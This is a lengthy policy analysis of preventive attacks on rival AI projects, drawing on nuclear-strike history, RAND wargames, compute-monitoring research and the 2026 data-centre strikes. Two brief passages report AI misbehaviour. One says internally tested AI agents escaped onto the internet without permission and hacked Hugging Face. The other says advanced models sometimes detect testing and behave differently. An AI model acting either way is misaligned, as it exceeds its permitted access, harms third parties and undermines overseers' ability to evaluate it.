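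Israel knew where the Iraqi reactor was and roughly when it would start operating, because France was building it openly. The reactor was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Israeli leaders did not trust the safeguards, and they thought they had to act before the reactor started up because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack.

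Scholars still disagree about whether the raid on Osirak slowed Iraq down. Dan Reiter (2005) and Richard Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), both doubt that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. The reactor could not have produced one by itself, since Iraq would also have had to extract plutonium from used fuel without the inspectors or the French noticing. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, goes further, arguing that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan and that the attack led Saddam to set up a secret, better-funded programme to enrich uranium. The outside world learned how big that programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

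Defenders of the raid reply that an oil-rich dictatorship did not buy that kind of reactor for research alone. Iraq lost its plutonium route, France did not replace the reactor, and ten years of secret enrichment work had still not produced a bomb when the Gulf War stopped it. Whether the raid delayed a bomb depends largely on what Iraq would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Luck also played a part, since Saddam might have had a bomb within a few years if he had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The evidence that the programme became larger and more secret after 1981 is stronger than the evidence that the raid caused an overall delay. A government that expected a strike on a data centre to stop a rival's AI programme would have to explain why the rival would not respond as Iraq did.

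Israel's raid on Syria in September 2007 turned out better for the attacker. Israeli intelligence had found a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al Kibar, in the eastern desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused. He wrote in his memoirs that bombing a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium.

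Israel then bombed the reactor itself and said nothing in public for more than a decade. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Fuhrmann notes that few governments condemned the raid. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and four years later it was in a civil war. Israel's silence gave the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, a way to avoid a war he would have lost. Neither the United States nor China could keep quiet about the bombing of a large data centre in Indiana or Inner Mongolia.

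### Iran, from Stuxnet to open war

Iran's programme was harder to stop because it had several sites and used centrifuges, which a country can build in large numbers and hide. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Reporters and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. Both governments feared that Iran would build a nuclear weapon, and sabotage offered a way to delay that without an air strike.

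Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the turn of 2010, and security researchers identified the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Some American officials claimed that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran had new machines running within months and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran did not respond with military force, but American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Stuxnet is evidence that a state can damage a rival's most valued project without starting a war, but that the benefit may be brief.

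Years before anyone bombed Iran's enrichment plants, Fuhrmann warned that attackers would probably have to destroy about half a dozen facilities to set the country's nuclear programme back significantly. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, but American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel and the United States were therefore attacking a capability, as a state that bombed an AI project would be.

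Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and then, with advance warning, fired some at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman in July put it at one to two years. The head of the IAEA thought Iran could resume some uranium enrichment within months. These estimates are partly compatible, because rebuilding a whole industry takes years, but a government with enough surviving uranium and some hidden centrifuges might make a single weapon much sooner.

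Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. When the United States and Israel went to war with it again at the end of February 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify its enriched uranium for eight months. The second war had wider aims than the first, so it does not prove that the June strikes failed. But those strikes had not settled the dispute, and they had left the attackers knowing less about the material that worried them most. The 2026 strikes hit nuclear sites again. One to two years is a reasonable upper estimate of the delay from the 2025 campaign alone. Any estimate of the further delay from 2026 depends on how much of the uranium Iran can still recover and whether being attacked twice has made its leaders more determined to have a bomb, and outsiders cannot easily judge either. Iran's retaliation in 2026 also reached American companies' data centres in the Gulf.

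### Which programmes were attacked

In a chapter that predates the strikes of 2025 and 2026, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The earliest were British and Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Most of the others were also wartime attacks, such as Iraq's repeated raids on Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. The United States hit Iraqi sites again in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998, while trying to enforce the terms that followed the Gulf War. Among the attacks he lists, only those on Osirak and al Kibar came without warning from a state that was not already fighting its target or enforcing terms on it.

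Governments also considered a number of attacks that they never made. Besides the American and Soviet cases above, Fuhrmann describes these:

| Would-be attacker | Target | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel's Dimona complex | 1967 | Egypt had plans but did not carry them out |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
| Libya | Israel's Dimona complex | After Osirak | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
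| India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | 1982–87 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off at the last minute |
| Pakistan | Indian nuclear sites | 1984 | Officials considered an attack but did not order one |
| South Korea | North Korea's Yongbyon complex | 1991 | Seoul considered a raid but did not order one |

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, statistically analysed which nuclear programmes other states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, between 1941 and 2000. Three conditions raised the odds: the two states had fought each other before, the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann thinks, for example, that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

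Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past conflict is statistically significant, at nearly three times its standard error. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified the cases well. There were so few attacks that adding or dropping a handful could affect the result.

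They also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states, which accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's later account, in which India dropped the Kahuta raid partly because it feared condemnation. A likely reason is that the data include attacks that leaders seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Leaders who fear the consequences may still order a plan for an attack and then decide not to use it.

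Two of the three conditions apply to both the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea in the 1950s and have divergent interests today. Only China meets the third, because it is autocratic, so on the nuclear record an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than the reverse. However, Chinese leaders may not find American democracy reassuring, and the sample contains few cases in which an autocracy had to judge a democracy's programme.

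### How far AI resembles the bomb

These earlier strikes most resemble a strike on a data centre in their targets. Osirak and al Kibar, like a frontier data centre, were fixed sites on which much of a programme depended. The United States has many such data centres, so it is more like Iran in 2025 than Syria in 2007. In 1991 the United States failed to attack some Iraqi facilities because it did not know where they were or that they existed.

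AI projects are also secretive, but about different things from nuclear programmes, which often hid their buildings. AI companies publicise their buildings, but outsiders find it much harder to learn what the newest model inside can do. The first Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests both came earlier than American analysts expected, even though the analysts were looking for physical plants and materials. Governments watching a rival's AI project may make errors at least as large.

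In almost every attack without warning, the attacker feared it would soon lose the chance to strike. For Osirak and al Kibar, the deadline was when the reactor began operating. Later, when Iran was moving enrichment into a mountain at Fordow, Israel's defence minister Ehud Barak warned that the programme would enter a "zone of immunity" that Israeli bombs could not reach. A data centre has no start-up date after which bombing it would contaminate a city. But leaders could still feel rushed if a rival was dispersing its chips, or if they expected the rival's AI to greatly improve its defences.

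Nuclear reactors, like data centres, can have civilian uses, but this has not always protected them. Osirak and Bushehr were both officially civilian, and Osirak was attacked despite inspections. Data centres serve far more people, since the same chips may also handle medical records and bank transfers, so an attack would do wider harm and cause more anger abroad.

Private ownership is a bigger difference. States owned the nuclear programmes in these cases, and Syria could deny there had been anything to bomb. A listed company would have to tell its shareholders and customers it had lost a site worth billions, so its government could hardly pretend nothing had happened. A government may also have less control over a company's research than over its own weapons laboratories, which would make it harder to stop the work in exchange for not being attacked.

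States that attacked nuclear programmes also had a fairly clear threshold by which to judge them. A bomb requires a known quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a test proves that a state has one. CNAS (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a discrete or observable event. Sarah Kreps, who compiled the nuclear data with Fuhrmann, argues in a paper for RAND's 2025 collection that most of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, because it gives states more time to miscalculate. She suggests that faster progress could therefore make relations more stable. This is hard to reconcile with the bargaining model, in which sudden shifts in power are the dangerous kind. Both could be right if ambiguity leads states to attack by mistake and rapid progress leads them to attack deliberately.

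AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon because its files are the finished product, so a copy stored elsewhere would survive the bombing of a data centre. Nuclear designs have spread too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from Europe and later sold them, and Iran's early centrifuges were based on them. But anyone with the designs still had to enrich uranium slowly, in a plant that an enemy could find.

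The nuclear record differs most from a clash over AI in the victim's ability to retaliate. Most attackers chose victims that could not respond with nuclear weapons. The only clear exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona complex in 1991, but Iraq was already at war and the missiles missed by a wide margin. No nuclear power has openly bombed another's nuclear programme. Moscow considered it in 1969 and Americans discussed it in the 1950s, but neither government went ahead, although each was much stronger than its rival. The United States and China could each destroy dozens of the other's cities. The attacks on Osirak and Natanz are therefore weak evidence of how often Washington or Beijing would bomb the other. The crises of 1949, 1964 and 1969 are better guides, although the rival had no usable nuclear force in any of them.

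### Rehearsing a crisis over AI

Because the nuclear cases leave so much open, researchers have begun to run simulated crises with human players. RAND built a game called Breakwater to do this. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a contest over AGI in which competitors might attack parts of each other's AI industry with military force, cyberattacks or other means. RAND wants to learn when they would attack, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the contest more or less stable. The report offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game. RAND can use a few games to decide which questions to study, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

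The results of another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, are easier to compare with the nuclear cases. A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes six sessions held in 2025, in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the US president's top security advisers. In the scenario, the advisers learned that a new Chinese AI system was repairing weaknesses in Chinese networks so fast that American spies were losing access they had had for years. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and the evidence suggested but did not prove that Beijing was responsible.

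Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". Israel had reasoned the same way about Osirak, but the players might lose their access within days. They also knew very little about what the Chinese system could do or how advanced comparable American models were.

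RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games in which the players' side was the target. In the games, China stirred up American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. An attacker might therefore hope to hit a data centre and escape blame for a while, which would have been almost impossible with an air raid on a reactor.

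The players in Cyber Surprise were more willing to act than most of the governments in the nuclear cases, but the games put them in a crisis from the start, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Indira Gandhi approved the attack on Kahuta and then cancelled it when it was about to happen. Cyber Surprise is therefore better evidence of what advisers would recommend in the first days of an AI crisis than of what a president would order. Its players also mostly chose sabotage and espionage, which the United States and Israel are thought to have tried against Iran some fifteen years before they bombed it.

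## Telling when a rival's AI project has become dangerous

A real government in the position of the Cyber Surprise players would probably know a good deal about its rival's data centres but much less about the AI running in them.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), investigators could look for undeclared ones in satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts, although they might still miss a well-hidden site.

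Electricity use is another sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which analysts studying a power grid could notice. A smaller cluster is easier to overlook. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, and cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than that, as do many factories and large hospitals. Monitoring power use also requires help from the electricity company, and one in a rival country is unlikely to give it.

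A government can also track a rival's chip purchases, which indicate how much computing the rival could do but not what it is for. It is hard to tell from electricity use whether a data centre is training a new model or running a finished one (inference), for example to answer customers' questions. The two need comparable amounts of power, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that in hourly readings training looks like any large, steady industrial load.

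Measuring closer to the hardware works better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on a single chip's power supply and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a meter for a whole building. Their method looks for the rhythm of training, which alternates between heavy computing and lighter communication about once a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide. They have not tested it on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

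Inspectors might be able to install such devices, but a foreign intelligence service rarely could. The readings also wouldn't show whether a project was dangerous. The "researchers" in an automated AI research loop are finished models, so running them is inference, as it is when the same models work for customers. Many of their experiments are training runs, but companies also train models for ordinary products.

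### What only insiders know

The most important facts about a project are how good its newest model is, what algorithms it uses and how the company uses the model internally. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. The co-authors include insiders such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The signs they would watch for include the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Some companies voluntarily publish part of this information, but current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify what companies must report.

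Foreign governments depend on spies, intercepted messages, leaks and what companies publish to judge how far a rival's AI project has advanced. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and to play it down to regulators. Even accurate figures can mislead. For example, Anthropic reports that AI systems write over 80 per cent of its approved code, but a company's research does not speed up in proportion to the code its AI writes.

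Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are not much more reliable for this purpose. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A government that relies on test scores could therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's system.

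Public releases are an outdated guide to what a company can do, because it may have been using a stronger model internally for months. Outsiders may first learn of such a model from something it does. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken a failed test for an American attack.

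### Arnold's four problems

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks poor visibility is the main weakness of MAIM, the proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two errors a watching state could make. It could mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one (a false positive) and attack needlessly, or it could miss a dangerous project (a false negative) and let the rival become dominant. Arnold identifies four problems that make these errors likely.

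**Governments may measure the wrong things.** Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and preparing to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, when China was only planning a nationwide cloud service. They could also miss a powerful new model design that didn't need unusually many chips. He gives the real example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after developing it for much less than American companies spent on their best models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 did not put China ahead, though, and the surprise did not last because DeepSeek published it. A project that kept a comparable advance secret would be more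 dangerous.

**Progress may be faster than intelligence work.** A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts had confirmed the first report of it, so the rival would miss the danger (a false negative). Leaders who know this may attack without waiting for confirmation, and so hit a project that was never close to a breakthrough. Arnold fears that each side will also worry that its rival thinks it is close and will attack, and will conclude that it must attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race mathematically and finds that uncertainty about a rival's progress also pushes each side to deploy its own AGI early. In the model, reliable evidence that the rival was far behind would remove this pressure.

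**The work is spread over many places.** Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. An intelligence service might watch the famous ones and miss a breakthrough at another. It might also mistake unrelated purchases by several companies for one secret programme. Arnold thinks the United States has the harder task because Chinese companies have close ties to their government and China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance, although many Chinese companies publish their models. The spread of work seems to be a less serious problem for projects that need enormous computing power, since few sites, especially in China, have enough chips.

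**Spying can prompt countermeasures that make a project harder to judge.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that spying on a rival's project is relatively easy. Arnold expects states to respond with secrecy, counterespionage and false information that makes their projects look less advanced, all of which would make rivals more likely to miss a dangerous project. If the watching state caught its rival lying, it might assume the worst about everything it could not see. A spy who can monitor a model may also be able to steal it, so the target has good reason to keep spies out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that weak security helps rivals see what a project is doing but also helps thieves. A laboratory that tightened its security only to stop theft could look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

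### No launch to detect

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI development with a nuclear attack. A government can see missiles coming, knows who fired them and has already decided to respond. No event in AI development is as clear. A rival may reach superintelligence through small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. For example, as Claude's share of Anthropic's research work grew during 2026, it would have been hard to say at what percentage Beijing should object.

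*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, explains why it is difficult to draw a red line, a limit that a rival must not cross, well before the danger point. AI models tend to improve at many things at once, so a company that trains a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding weaknesses in software, so spying on them would not reliably reveal this either. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training is over.

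Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI points out that this is circular, because the threat works only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, which it needs the inspections to do. MIRI would prefer a line based on something easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States would then be less likely to miss a dangerous project, but the line would also forbid a great deal of harmless computing.

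### Would automated research be noticeable?

Hendrycks replied to his critics that fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems could serve as a red line. He expected it to "take months and be discernible", and thought rivals could disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja develop this reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), where they distinguish fully autonomous research from today's AI-assisted research. They write that, in most projections, fully autonomous research would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

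Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This estimate is reasonable but far from certain. It assumes that each advance keeps bringing gains as past research did and that nothing else slows the work, such as a shortage of computing power. MIRI notes that other researchers think the process could be too fast for anyone to notice and respond.

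It is much less clear that a rival would notice. The company's research managers would know, and so might its own government if the law required reports. A foreign government would need a source inside the company or access to its internal systems. From outside, thousands of AI systems improving the next model would look much like thousands writing software for customers. Even a well-placed spy might struggle to tell when the research had become fully autonomous, for example if people still approved the plans once a week.

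There might be indirect signs, such as new models coming out faster or the company limiting service to customers because it needs the chips for research. But these signs could have innocent explanations, and some would appear only after the research had been under way for months. Suppose it takes nine months to produce a dangerous lead. If the first credible report arrives after three months and analysts need another three to confirm it, leaders would have three months left to negotiate or act, and they would have no time left if producing the lead took only six months.

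Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could clarify their limits for AI through continuing talks. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because a country would know if its power grid failed, even if it was unsure how to respond, but might not know that a rival had automated its research.

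They are right that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and this is a good defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But they also accept that poor visibility "plausibly would drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation", so they concede that a government could attack by mistake.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a government assesses 200 of a rival's AI projects, and 10 are dangerous, meaning that they would give the rival dominance if nobody stopped them. The government's analysts are right 90 per cent of the time about both dangerous and harmless projects. They raise the alarm about 9 of the 10 dangerous projects, but also about 19 of the 190 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 28 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are correct.

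The result depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are, which nobody knows. It also depends on whether a second, independent source confirms the alarm. The table assumes that both sources are right 90 per cent of the time.

| Share of projects that are dangerous | Alarms from one source that are correct | Alarms from two independent sources that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 45% |
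| 1 in 20 | 32% | 81% |
| 1 in 5 | 69% | 95% |

The 90 per cent figure is optimistic, or at least untested, because intelligence services have no past cases of dangerous AGI projects to check their record against.

In the example of 200 projects, waiting for a second source would reduce the false alarms from 19 to about 2, but the government would miss about 2 of the dangerous projects instead of 1. Getting a second source also takes time, and the two sources may not be independent. For example, two agencies may be relying on the same intercepted message.

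A single alarm could still make an attack look worthwhile. In the earlier example of a limited strike, leaders who feared domination as much as a major war would attack once they thought the project had more than a 30 per cent chance of leading to dominance. One alarm would raise their estimate from 5 to 32 per cent, so they would attack, and about two times out of three they would hit a harmless project.

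## Judging whether an attack would stop the project

A government could correctly identify a dangerous project and still achieve little by attacking it if the work continued elsewhere. In the inequality for a limited strike, s is the chance that the strike would prevent the rival's dominance, and it depends on how much the rival would lose and how fast it could recover. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, which provides some direct evidence on both points, although those wars had little to do with AI.

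### The attacks of 2026

Early on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Iran was attacking Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for the American and Israeli air campaign that had just begun. At the time, it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon's buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Iran's later statements made this seem more likely. By April its Revolutionary Guards had named 18 American companies as legitimate military targets, according to ServerNews' *Иран угрожал США уничтожением ИИ ЦОД OpenAI Stargate в ОАЭ*. They also claimed to have attacked an Oracle site in Dubai, which Oracle did not confirm.

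Amazon divides each of its regions into zones of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep a second copy of their work nearby. The Bahrain region still went offline completely when a second zone failed in April. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, because the damage exceeded what its duplicate zones could withstand. Most customers had moved their work out of Bahrain before the region failed, because Amazon had been advising them to since March, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

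On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that only about one client in 20 lost service, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said the company had in effect doubled its capacity in preparation for an attack. By early October, Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications for about a month.

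Ukraine responded in October by attacking three data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search engine company: Sasovo on the 8th, Kaluga on the 9th and Vladimir on the 11th. The attacks closed Sasovo and Vladimir and disabled part of Kaluga. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was answering Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres "in mirror-like fashion", according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). Russians had trouble paying in shops, ordering taxis and using the websites of other companies that rented Yandex's computers.

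On 14 October drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo. Kommersant's *Беспилотники добрались до серверов* (2026) reports that part of the site was already in use and that a woman in the town died in the raid. Four days later a drone hit a data centre of VK, a Russian social media company. Sberbank and VK both said their services were working normally.

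Yandex restored its key services only by the end of October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, work that usually takes months. In November the company admitted that it could not restore 2.84 per cent of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

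Iran has also threatened a much larger AI site that it has not attacked. In April its armed forces published a video that presented Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. The United States had just threatened to destroy Iranian power stations and bridges. At the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centres in the Middle East. Cook (2026) reports in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* that Rezaei made the threat conditional on new American strikes. He was trying to deter an attack on Iran rather than slow down American AI.

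### How far the evidence reaches

Large fixed sites have proved easy to hit, even in a country with extensive air defences. Before the October strikes, the Kremlin had ordered data centre operators to prepare for drone attacks. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir strike. Enough still got through to close the site. At a plausible price of $50,000 each, the 479 drones cost about $24 million in total, and many were probably heading for other targets, while a frontier data centre costs tens of billions of dollars.

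Distance would make such an attack harder against the United States or China. Both have more room than the Gulf states to build far from any likely war zone, and Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* notes that Iran cannot reach American soil with the means it used in the Gulf. An attacker striking across an ocean or a continent would need weapons far more expensive than short-range drones, or would have to act covertly.

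None of the attackers said it wanted to stop transformative AI. Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, so it was at first uncertain whether Ukraine had aimed at Yandex. After the Sberbank strike, CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* said the series of strikes appeared to target Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. Ukraine may well have welcomed a setback to Russian AI, but it was fighting an invader and had many other reasons to disrupt the Russian economy.

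The sites were also small compared with those that train the most advanced models. Yandex designed its Kaluga data centre, which it has called its most powerful in Russia, for 63 megawatts, about a sixteenth of the capacity at New Carlisle in Indiana. Russia is a nuclear power, but its AI industry is well behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* therefore predicts that the strikes will have minimal effect on the global AI race. Amazon is a leading American company, but the buildings it lost were in two small Gulf states and served ordinary cloud customers.

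The war historian OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to attack data centres in conflicts short of war too. Such an attack would be much closer to a preventive strike on an AI project, but all the 2026 attacks took place in wars already under way.

### A service, a training run, a stock of chips or a capability

An attack might interrupt a service, such as a chatbot or a payment system. It might also halt a training run, destroy a stock of chips, or remove the rival's ability to build and run advanced AI. Interrupting services may be enough for a state that wants to hurt an enemy's economy, but a state that fears domination has to deal with the rival's ability to build and run advanced AI.

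The 2026 attacks interrupted many services, some for weeks and others for more than six months. Interruptions would also delay an automated AI research loop, but the company running it could give its own research priority over its customers. Suppose it uses 40 per cent of its computing power for research and 60 per cent for customers, and an attack destroys half of the total. It could keep all its research going and still serve customers at a sixth of the previous level, so the public would see a severe outage even though the research had not slowed.

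Destroying a data centre would not necessarily end the training run there. Developers regularly store copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. If a recent checkpoint survives at another site, the developer loses only the training done since it was saved, but still needs enough chips to continue.

Suppose a run would take 90 days on four equal sites, and an attack destroys one site after 30 days. The remaining 60 days of work would take 80 days on three sites, so the run would finish 20 days late. If the whole run were instead at the destroyed site, and the company could free only half as many chips elsewhere, the remaining work would take 120 days and the run would finish 60 days late. Moving and restarting the work would lengthen both delays. The attacker would also have to know that the important run was under way, which is hard to tell from outside.

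Losing chips can do more lasting harm, but outsiders may misjudge how many a strike has destroyed. Yandex's three sites held its three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that, a few days after the attacks, computing specialists thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three machines. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing the Nvidia chips to take years. On 26 October Yandex announced that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places and would use them to train models again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

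Yandex has a commercial reason to play down its losses, so its statement is not conclusive. If it is true, Ukraine shut down the buildings and interrupted the services but destroyed none of the chips in those machines. A government that bombed a rival's data centre would face the same uncertainty. It might believe a false report that the chips had survived and attack again, or a false report that they had been destroyed and relax too early.

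The supercomputers are also too small to show whether a company could rescue a frontier cluster. According to Yandex's specifications, they contain fewer than 4,000 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. ServerNews reports that the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is planned to have 500,000 AI chips. Even if most of those chips survived an attack, their owner would need somewhere else with enough power and cooling to run them.

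Losing chips does more harm to a country that can't easily buy replacements. Sanctions force Russia to import chips through intermediaries at high prices. China is also short of advanced chips, so if an American attack destroyed a large Chinese cluster, China would probably take longer to recover than the United States would after a Chinese attack of the same size. American companies have more chips at other sites, and the US government could press Nvidia to supply them first. That advantage would shrink if the crisis also cut off supplies from Taiwan.

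A capability is the hardest of the four to destroy because little of it depends on one building. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Few researchers work at the data centres, so most would survive an attack and remember which methods had worked. Other sites could take over part of the work while the company replaced its lost chips.

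*AI Sovereignty*, by Clancy and Naugle (2026), models a country's AI power as the product of several inputs, including chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people. In the model, a shortage of one input leads the country to invest in more of it, and some inputs take much longer to build up than others. The model is qualitative, so it cannot predict how long recovery would take. But it helps explain why a country that had lost a data centre but kept its engineers would be much better placed to rebuild than one starting from nothing. Iraq also kept its scientists after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, and then built a larger nuclear programme in secret.

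An attack could still suspend a capability temporarily. A rival that had saved its model's files would still need chips to run thousands of copies of the model, or to carry out the experiments that an automated research loop requires. If the attacker destroyed most of the rival's computing power, the rival would know how to build dangerous AI but could not do so quickly. It would also have a strong reason to keep more copies of its models in more places, which would give thieves more chances to steal one.

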